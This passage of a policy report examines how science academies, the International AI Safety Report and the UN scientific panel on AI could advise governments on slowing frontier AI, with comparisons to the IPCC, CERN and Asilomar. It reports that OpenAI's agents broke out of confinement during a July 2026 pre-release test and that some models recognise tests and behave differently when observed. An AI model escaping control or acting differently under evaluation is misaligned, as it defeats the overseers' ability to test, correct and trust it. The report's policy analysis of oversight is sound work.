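- a 2024 group on using AI responsibly in scientific research
- a 2025 consensus report on AI and the future of work
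- a 2025 consensus report on AI in biotechnology, including its possible misuse
- the 2026 consultation on cybersecurity

None of these projects addressed whether companies should develop frontier AI more slowly, and no other national academy appears to have published an assessment of it.

The National Academies' own rules make it awkward for them to advise on whether to slow AI down. In *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, they promise to avoid projects that would require value judgements, lack sufficient evidence or look like advocacy. They also want each project to have a sponsor or other decision-maker who can act on the advice. The decision to slow AI down is partly a value judgement, and the president, who could act on the advice, has already rejected a slowdown.

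These rules are less strict than they sound. The academies' guidelines for reviewers allow conclusions based on value judgements if the committee acknowledges them and gives its reasons, and academy committees have addressed ethically contested subjects before, including gene editing. Congress could also ask only factual questions, such as how often current safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, what researchers could learn from an extra year, or whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. A good answer about the extra year would bear on the dispute between Amodei and Lifland without the committee taking a position on a slowdown. Under the charter, the academy would find it hard to refuse such a request.

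Britain's Royal Society has also concentrated on how AI affects research, both in *Science in the age of AI* and at a forum it held with the US National Academy of Sciences in 2024. The two presidents, Adrian Smith and Marcia McNutt, called this a "pivotal moment in the history of science" in the academies' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025). Academies know research best, so it is natural for them to start there. But even good advice on using AI in research doesn't help a government decide how fast companies like OpenAI should develop it.

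Outside the West, academies have been more concerned about missing out on AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Indian National Science Academy and 11 others endorsed the BRICS Science Academies Forum's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development and Strengthening Global South Cooperation* (2026). BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. The academies complained that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". They wanted more AI for tuberculosis screening, farming and flood warnings, and proposed a shared research network that would also work on ethical and regulatory guidelines.

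The BRICS academies did not discuss slowing AI development. Their silence is weak evidence that they would oppose it. A slowdown at the American frontier could delay tools they want, but it could also give their countries time to catch up. They insisted that regulation respect each country's particular circumstances, which would make a common limit on the pace of development harder to negotiate. The Chinese academy is a state institution that runs research institutes, so it is less independent of its government than the American academy is. Washington may learn more from its signature about what Beijing will accept than about what Chinese scientists think.

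### Joint statements to world leaders

Every year the science academies of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, write joint statements for the G7 leaders' summit. Expert groups draft the statements, every academy reviews and approves them, and the leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, pass them to each government (Royal Society of Canada, *G7 science academies present joint statements ahead 2026 leaders’ summit in Paris*, 2026). Academies can decline to sign but rarely do.

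The academies came closest to addressing the pace of AI development in the G7 Science Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024). They wrote that as AI becomes more capable and harder to control, "formal safety guarantees will be required before deployment can proceed". They wanted strict testing, ideally by independent bodies, and monitoring after release. They said society should draw "the red lines" through regulators and democratic processes, and developers should have to show that their systems do not cross them. This is close to Tegmark's case for regulating AI as governments regulate drugs. Under this approach, the public would decide questions of value, and technical experts would check whether AI systems comply.

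A rule based on this statement might slow companies a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what governments accept as a guarantee. In computer science, a formal guarantee usually means a mathematical proof, and nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will behave safely in every situation. If governments demanded such a proof, companies could not release their most capable models. If they accepted good test results instead, the delay might last only weeks. The condition also applies to deployment, not training, so it would not have prevented the July break-out, which happened during a test before release.

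*Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues*, a list kept by the National Academies, describes the joint statements as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive." The 2024 statement fits that description poorly, because its demand for guarantees before deployment is a policy recommendation. The academies may have felt able to make it because a joint statement is only a few pages long and does not go through the same process as a consensus report. For the same reason, a joint statement gives a government much less evidence to rely on.

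In 2025 the G7 academies issued statements on advanced technology and data security, on climate and health, and on migration. The three statements for 2026 covered the Arctic, large satellite constellations and brain health, according to the Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026). The academies submitted these in May, before the July break-out, so they can hardly have chosen the topics to avoid the argument that followed.

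The academies of the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, listed AI among five themes in 2024, when Brazil was host. The American academy led the work in 2026. On 10 November, two months after Amodei's call for a slowdown, it released a statement on technology for natural disasters such as earthquakes and floods. *Managing natural disasters through international cooperation* (2026), from the German national academy Leopoldina, summarised the recommendations, which include common data standards and better access to satellite images. Work on the statement had begun well before November, and an annual statement on a preselected subject is poorly suited to a dispute that developed within weeks. The American academy will also host the G7 academies in 2027 and could propose the pace of AI as a subject.

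Leaders may ignore what the academies write, and the academies' influence is hard to measure. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a global network of academies, compared the academies' statements with the declarations that leaders issued after their summits. If the statements and declarations agree, the leaders may have taken the scientists' advice, or both groups may have been responding to the same news.

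### Whether people trust scientists

Advocates of a larger role for academies often call them trusted, and surveys partly support this. In October 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Fewer than half felt the same about business leaders, and only about a third about elected officials. The heads of AI companies did worse still, with 74% of Americans telling Quinnipiac that they trusted them little or not at all. The two pollsters asked different questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

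Confidence in scientists has become more partisan. In April 2020, 91% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them. By October 2024, the figures were 88% and 66%. But most Republicans still had that confidence, so an academy report could reach many people who would ignore a Democratic senator.

Trust is also moderately high in most other countries. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 and scored their trust in scientists from 1 to 5. The average was 3.62, and the United States scored 3.86. Egypt scored highest, at 4.30, and Albania lowest, at 3.05, which is still above the midpoint of the scale.

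However, these surveys asked about scientists in general. Someone may trust the researchers who develop vaccines but have no opinion about the National Academies, or may distrust people who work on AI. In 2025 Yotam Ophir and colleagues reported that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, though the parties differed less in their views of AI scientists. An academy might therefore gain from appointing a committee that is not mostly AI researchers, although it would then have to answer the complaint that the members did not know the subject.

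People can also trust scientists to establish facts without wanting them to decide policy. In the same Pew survey, 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates about science, while 48% wanted them to stick to the facts and stay out. Most Democrats favoured an active role and most Republicans did not. An academy that recommended an AI slowdown could lose some of the Republican trust that would make its advice useful.

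### Money and political pressure

Federal agencies pay for much of the academies' work, so the government can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. In fiscal year 1997 the federal government provided about $145 million, according to the GAO's *The National Academy of Sciences and the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998), an audit for Congress. The academies say their federally sponsored work will change with each administration's priorities. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled some of their contracts, and they laid off staff.

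Private money can reduce this dependence. A 1993 executive order, reproduced by Justia, lists private gifts among the ways to cover the academies' expenses, and the academies used private money for both the cybersecurity consultation and the fast climate report. But many wealthy donors made their fortunes in technology. In June 2026 McNutt urged scientists to work more closely with industry, while also pushing back against political interference in research. Colette Delawalla, who runs the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, called the move toward industry "the selling out of science to the Tech Bros" (Mogensen 2026, *U.S. science must innovate or die, National Academy of Sciences president says*). If more laboratories take AI companies' money, the academies will find it harder to recruit independent committees on AI. With a fixed sum from Congress to spend on subjects they choose, the academies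 would not have to rely on agencies or donors, though Congress could withdraw the money if it objected to a report.

A dispute over climate science shows how political pressure can reach the academies. The academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, produced a manual to help judges assess scientific evidence. The center removed the manual's chapter on climate science after it drew heavy criticism. In August 2026 the National Academy of Sciences took the chapter off its own website while an independent review examined how the chapter was produced. The academy's *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) stressed that the review concerned the procedure and not the validity of climate science.

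The academy deserves some credit for investigating complaints about its work, and the review may find mistakes. But the academies also promise in their principles not to remove past reports that have passed review. The academy could reply that a chapter in a joint manual is not one of its reports, or that it has withdrawn the chapter only temporarily. Members of a committee on the pace of AI would still notice that the academy had taken down a chapter after criticism, and might soften a conclusion they expected to anger the president.

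### Expertise and access to models

Academies elect people for long records of achievement, so their members are unlikely to include many of the young engineers who build frontier models, but their committees can include outsiders. The conflict-of-interest rules are a bigger obstacle, since many of the people who know most about training frontier models work for the companies that build them. The academies could appoint one or two of these people under the exception for unavoidable conflicts, or leave them off the committee and question them as witnesses. Using them as witnesses seems better, because they could explain how a model works without voting on whether it is safe.

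Committees also cannot make companies hand over models or internal test results. Written evidence from outsiders normally goes into a public file, so a company that submitted such results might reveal them to its competitors. The law allows exceptions for trade secrets and classified information, but a company can still refuse to cooperate. A committee that relied on published research would know less than the companies, and its information would be months out of date. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in each company could give the committee their findings, but only if the companies or a law allowed it.

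### Proposals for a larger role

In 2024 a group that the National Academy of Sciences helped convene proposed a Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science within the National Academies. Jamieson and McNutt explain why in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*. AI systems are often too opaque for researchers to explain how the systems reached a result, and they can invent convincing images and data, so other scientists may struggle to check the work. The council would monitor such problems and regularly update its guidance. Its role would be only advisory, and its guidance would be for scientists who use AI rather than companies that build it.

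A council with a broader remit could advise on frontier AI too. Regular updates would suit the subject better than a single large report, because the academies do not revise a consensus report once its findings go out of date. A "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, would also do its own research.

Congress can also give academy reports more force without letting the academies make the decision. Under the Agent Orange Act of 1991, academy committees regularly reviewed the evidence linking herbicides used in the Vietnam War to veterans' illnesses. The secretary of veterans affairs then had 60 days to decide whether to presume that military service had caused a given disease. The scientists only advised, but the secretary could not ignore the report. A similar law on AI could require the president to answer each academy report publicly within 60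 days, which would put a refusal like Trump's on the record alongside the evidence.

The law gave the academy more power over the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to set radiation limits "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings. An academy committee found no scientific reason to end the risk assessment at 10,000 years. The EPA ended it there anyway, but in 2004 a federal court struck down that part of the rule, so the agency extended the period to a million years. Scientists had in effect vetoed part of a regulation, but politicians still decided whether to build the store, which has never opened.

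Congress could require an AI regulator to follow the academy's findings on which safety tests work, while leaving elected officials to decide how much risk to accept. Lifting the ban proposed in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would require a stronger role for a scientific body, which would have to certify that scientists agreed. If the academy did this, it could keep the ban in place by refusing to certify agreement, and voters could not remove the scientists responsible. The academy would also need the agreement of scientists in other countries to call the result a broad consensus, and a Chinese government that distrusted American institutions would have little reason to accept its verdict.

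## International scientific panels on AI

The Chinese government might accept a verdict from an international panel with Chinese members even if it would reject the same verdict from an American academy. Two groups of this kind now assess AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both groups inform governments but do not recommend policies or have the power to stop a company from training a model.

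### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report began at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 countries, the European Union and the UN backed the idea. Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that it was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to the UK government, an interim version came out in 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, before a summit in France. The second edition came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

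More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Three groups then commented on a combined draft: advisers nominated by governments, senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers chose which comments to use and had full control of the text, so neither China nor OpenAI could remove a sentence. The drawback is that no government has agreed to the findings, so ministers can ignore them without contradicting themselves.

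The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. They found that testing models before release had become harder, because models could more often tell a test from real use. They also found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By 8 May, when the edition was only three months old, the best model on METR's benchmark had reached just over three hours, though the two measurements may differ somewhat in method.

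### How the UN panel came about

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up an advisory body on governing AI. A year later its members proposed a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, as The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, which it adopted without a vote, according to its records.

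The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how to choose the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had to hold an open call, consider governments' nominations and recommend a list that balanced regions and sexes. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, though the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Members serve for three years and do not represent their governments.

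More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The 40 members chosen come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). China and Russia voted in favour. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

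The panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it can add short thematic briefs. It reviews existing research but does no experiments, and it has no power to demand information from companies. It depends partly on donations. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027.

The resolution excludes military AI. This is a serious gap, because much of what the United States might lose by falling behind China is military. As a result, the panel can assess the dangers of developing AI quickly more fully than those of slow development.

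### Evidence that arrives too late

The UN panel met for the first time in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from different backgrounds had kept only what they could broadly agree on.

The report's most important finding for the pace of AI is that governments face what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The panel gives several reasons for the delay. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models have memorised the answers to public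 tests, and others can recognise a test and may behave differently during it. Researchers have done little to develop tests for agents that work for long periods without supervision.

Bengio and colleagues had described the same dilemma in February, and they gave equal weight to the opposite mistake, in which a government acts too early and may entrench rules that don't work. Dean Ball makes the same objection to early regulation.

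A government can work out when waiting is the worse mistake by comparing the expected losses from waiting and from restricting a new kind of AI now. Suppose the AI has a probability *p* of being dangerous and, if it is, a probability *q* of causing harm before there is clear evidence of the danger. Restricting it now causes a loss of *C* and prevents a harm of size *H*. A government that waits loses *H* if the harm comes first, and *C* if the evidence comes first and it then restricts the AI. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p* × (*qH* + (1 − *q*)*C*).

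If *p* and *q* are both 10%, restricting the AI now is better only when the harm would be more than 91 times as bad as the restriction. If *p* stays at 10% but *q* is 50%, that threshold falls to 19 times. The panel did not estimate *q*, but its finding suggests that *q* may be high. The calculation assumes that the restriction works. If it might fail, the harm would have to be even greater to justify it.

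The panel also acknowledged that it could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or about how much AI helps people who want to start a pandemic. It found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but little evidence that they worked.

### The report's use in Geneva

Governments received the report five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The co-chairs had described it as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that build no AI (Mila). A delegate from Senegal, for instance, could use the same facts as one from the United States.

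At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should test models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

The resolution gave the Geneva meeting no such power. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Governments are to seek "common understandings" only around the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and these will then feed into another UN review. The panel had warned that evidence might come too late, but it had to submit its own evidence to a process that could not reach any agreement for almost a year.

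### The September brief

The panel published its first thematic brief, about the July break-out by OpenAI's agents, on 21 September 2026. The brief came out two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, whereas a typical American academy study takes more than a year.

Researchers had long warned that loss of control over AI requires a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that permits it. Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel concluded that stopping the agents in this case did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate when a severe loss of control might happen or how likely it was. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without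 recommending any.

The panel gave up some checking to work this fast. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the press release was more dramatic than the findings. The claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with other research behind it. Speed also depended on the companies, and the panel would have had very little to write about if OpenAI had disclosed nothing. The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by the research group METR, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

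Two months was much faster than a year, but still too slow to influence the argument over a slowdown, because Trump had rejected Amodei's call eight days earlier. In its July report, the panel cited a study which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. With a doubling time of *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in *t* months. The table shows how much it would grow while a panel worked, if the trend continued.

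| Delay | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months, as for the September brief | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| One year, as for the annual report | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Six years, as for a climate assessment | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

The bottom row shows why a panel on AI cannot keep to the climate panel's timetable. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last six years.

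### What the climate panel has achieved

The UN's environment and weather agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, and that each cycle of reports takes six to seven years. Delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists present can refuse changes that contradict the full report.

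| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2023 | 2025 | 1988 |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members | Help set questions, review drafts, approve summaries |
| Time between main reports | About one year | One year | Six to seven years |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change |

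Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dispute a finding later, because its own delegates have accepted the wording. It also gives governments a chance to remove text that embarrasses them. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

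Approving the summary of a scientific panel's report does not commit governments to act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

An IPCC report has preceded every major climate treaty. The first came out in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention, the second came before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and the fifth came before the Paris Agreement of 2015. The reports were probably not the only cause, since many governments already wanted a treaty, but they gave negotiators an account of the facts that few delegations could openly reject. They have had less effect on emissions. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher in 2023 than in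 1990.

### Where AI differs from the climate

A few companies hold the best evidence about frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues can invite OpenAI to comment on a draft, but they cannot make it disclose a failed safety test. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the temperature of the sea without an oil company's permission, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the measurement.

AI also changes faster than the physical processes the IPCC assesses. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way from one IPCC report to the next, so new studies add to the old ones, but researchers may learn little about an AI model from a study of its predecessor. Unlike the climate, some AI models also apparently behave differently when scientists observe them.

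In one respect, AI is easier to deal with than climate change. Greenhouse gases come from billions of cars, farms and boilers in every country, whereas the UN panel found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. An agreement between these two governments would cover about 90% of that computing power, so a panel on AI would need to persuade far fewer people than the IPCC does.

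### Independence from governments and companies

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a scientific panel needs both credibility and legitimacy. Its findings are credible if the scientists are free to say what governments don't want to hear, and governments see them as legitimate if the panel pays attention to their priorities and circumstances. Governments therefore need to be involved enough that the findings are hard to ignore, but not so much that they damage the panel's credibility.

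During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the UN panel, and richer countries strongly opposed this. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel to write its own. Oweke saw this as both a freedom and a burden for the 40 members, who mostly meet online and do not know the UN well. He doubted that the panel could stay independent of the technology industry, because four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

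The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which working groups would report twice a year and a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Objectors could then record their disagreement without deleting anything, which seems better than the IPCC's method for a subject that changes this fast.

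A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on wealth from the technology sector) but not the amounts or conditions, and it did not publish its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence. Dignum had herself served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

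The UN answered part of this complaint in September, when it stated that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so governments do not filter them as they do IPCC summaries. The question of donors became more pressing when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding, but the panel could easily protect its reputation by publishing every member's interests and excusing members from subjects in which they have a stake.

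Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreement that it is mandated to document. The July report states that members broadly agree but do not necessarily endorse every point. It does not show who disagreed about what, so readers cannot see the range of opinion, which is widest on the largest risks.

They also criticize the panel for warning against relying on companies' own tests and then relying heavily on evidence from companies and people close to those companies. This criticism is harder to address. Better disclosure rules would not solve the problem, because outsiders have little other evidence to use.

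### A definition without developers

The UN panel's July report describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that this leaves out the people who build them. He compared it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", a phrase it dropped in 2023. The European Union's AI Act describes AI as "designed" to operate with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The UN panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives.

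Salvaggio worries that lawmakers will copy the definition. If a law defines AI as something that acts by itself, a company whose agents break into a hospital's computers may find it easier to deny responsibility. He also thinks warnings about powerful machines help the industry by advertising its products.

The rest of the July report partly answers Salvaggio's criticism. He acknowledges that in one passage the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The panel also observes that private companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. There was also a reason to drop the phrase "human-defined objectives", because one of the panel's main worries is that training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose.

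A definition can mention developers without implying that they chose every goal. "Systems that people design and train, and that may acquire goals their developers did not intend" would cover the July break-out and still make clear who built the agents. Salvaggio is right that the omission was avoidable, though a court would consult the wording of a statute before a UN report.

### Overlap between the two groups

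Bengio leads both the UN panel and the Safety Report, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report as evidence, including for its claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A minister who sees this conclusion in both places may think two groups of scientists reached it independently, when the panel was partly repeating the report.

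Duplication also takes up experts' time. The UN now has another group, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the chief executives of Amazon and Salesforce. It planned its first meeting for 8 July, the day after the Geneva Dialogue ended (Common Dreams). Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and for shrinking donations, so such overlap is unsurprising.

There is still a case for keeping both the Safety Report and the UN panel. The Safety Report examines frontier risks in more depth, while the UN panel also covers languages that AI systems handle badly, farming and schools. The UN panel has a formal mandate from almost every government, and the Safety Report would continue if the General Assembly changed that mandate. They would be more useful as checks on each other if different people led them.

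### American opposition

The United States let the General Assembly create the panel in August 2025, then voted against appointing its members six months later. In between, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Bengio and colleagues also do not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report, although many American researchers helped to write it.

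Kratsios's objection does not fit the UN panel very well, because the panel controls nothing and cannot even recommend a policy. The objection is more reasonable as a worry about what the panel might lead to. The IPCC could not control anything either, but its first report helped lead to a treaty within two years.

China's vote in favour shows that it is willing to have an international panel study AI. The vote shows less about whether China would accept limits, since the panel cannot impose any. The US government has the most power over frontier AI companies, but it has made no commitment to consider the panel's findings. An American president could dismiss an unwelcome report by pointing out that the US had opposed the panel from the start.

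### A "CERN for AI"

In May 2025 the science academies of the G7 countries called for an AI research collaborative similar to CERN, where many countries share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. The collaborative would give researchers around the world fair access to computing, help them build datasets and let them learn from one another, according to Science Japan's *G-Science Academies call for establishing an AI research collaborative* (2025).

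An international AI laboratory would help with the problem of companies keeping evidence secret. Its scientists could train models openly, examine them at every stage and publish what went wrong. A scientific panel could then cite tests that no company had designed. The laboratory would need only a founding agreement on funding and voting, not power over companies. Twelve countries signed CERN's founding agreement in 1953, and its members now pay according to their national income.

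Cost is the main difficulty. CERN spends between $1 billion and $2 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each invested more than $60 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. A laboratory with CERN's budget would study models well behind the frontier, and some dangers may appear only in the most capable ones.

Other people use the name for a much more ambitious idea, an international laboratory that alone could build the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one called MAGIC (Multinational AGI Consortium), with a ban on such work everywhere else. The laboratory would end the race between companies and could set its own pace. It would also concentrate power in the way Ball fears, so its members would have to agree on who could use the results.

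CERN is a poor model for a laboratory that would build dangerous AI. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results, and other countries are free to build accelerators. The AI laboratory would have to keep its models secret, and its founders would have to shut down competing projects.

### Panels whose findings trigger action

Several AI companies have promised that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, they will add safeguards or hold it back. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks containing such promises in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the UN panel pointed out that no outsider verifies them. Governments could write similar promises into a treaty, with politicians choosing the thresholds and penalties in advance and scientists only measuring whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, governments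 might agree that if a model escaped from confinement in more than one test run in 1,000, nobody would train a more capable one for six months.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, partly ties its rules to scientific assessments, though governments still decide whether to change them. Members must review their controls at least every four years in light of those assessments. They can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new treaty.

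An AI treaty could reverse the default by having a limit take effect when the panel reports and end only if governments vote to lift it. Under a similar rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one member demands an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever demanded one, probably because that would amount to a public accusation. An AI panel would therefore need the right to start its own inspections.

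Automatic triggers also produce false alarms. Suppose the panel tests 20 safe models a year, and each has a 5% chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. A few needless pauses could destroy support for the treaty. If a model had to fail two independent tests to trigger a pause, the yearly chance of a false alarm would fall to about 5%. However, if each test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring both would catch only 81%. How to weigh needless pauses against missed dangers is a value judgment, which governments should make before the first test.

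| Proposal | Powers | Access | Treaty or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing UN panel with better evidence | To demand documents and test results in confidence | Unreleased models, safety tests, incident reports | National laws in countries with frontier companies |
| Research laboratory, as the G7 academies proposed | None over companies | Shared computing and data | An agreement on funding and votes |
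| Laboratory with a monopoly on frontier AI | Sole right to train the most capable models | Chips, data and engineers that companies now have | A ban on such training elsewhere, with inspections |
| Panel that triggers limits | To inspect, and to certify that a model has crossed a threshold | Models, training records and data centres | Agreed tests, limits and penalties, binding at least the United States and China |

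Giving the existing panel more access is the most practical of these proposals because it doesn't require a treaty. Congress could require American companies to report serious incidents to the panel confidentially, and other countries could require the same of theirs. Evidence would then appear sooner, even if no government had promised to act on it.

Binding triggers are much less likely now. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, and the American government has opposed even a panel without powers. Congress could instead pass a law whose limits took effect only once China had adopted equivalent ones and inspectors could check them. American companies would not have to slow down alone, and the Chinese government would know in advance which limits the United States would adopt in return.

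## Past technologies on which the public and scientists were consulted

Nobody has yet tried a binding trigger or a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI, but governments have consulted scientists and the public about other risky technologies and then had to deal with the consequences of the decision. Four well-documented cases concern recombinant DNA, human embryos, genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

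### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues feared that someone might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. In July 1974 they published a letter asking other scientists to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 they held a conference at Asilomar, California, to decide whether the pause should end.

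The scientists agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues proposed four levels of containment to match the estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks, shower before leaving, and use weakened bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with toxin genes, would have to wait. The rules would be strict at first, and scientists would revise them as they learned more.

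The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, drew heavily on the Asilomar advice in guidelines it released on 23 June 1976. These bound only the researchers it funded. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser point out that almost everyone who had shaped the advice was a life scientist, in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025).

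On the evening the guidelines came out, Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory there at P3, the second-highest level of containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might make something that "slips beyond control". He was an old enemy of the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*), and it later extended the moratorium.

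The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He told the council why he had not appointed experts (City of Cambridge, 1976). Scientists disagreed about the danger, so he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without a settled view, and some had an interest in doing the experiments. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Instead he picked residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nurse. Two were doctors, so the board was not wholly lay, and he chose all the members himself, whereas a modern citizens' assembly is a random sample.

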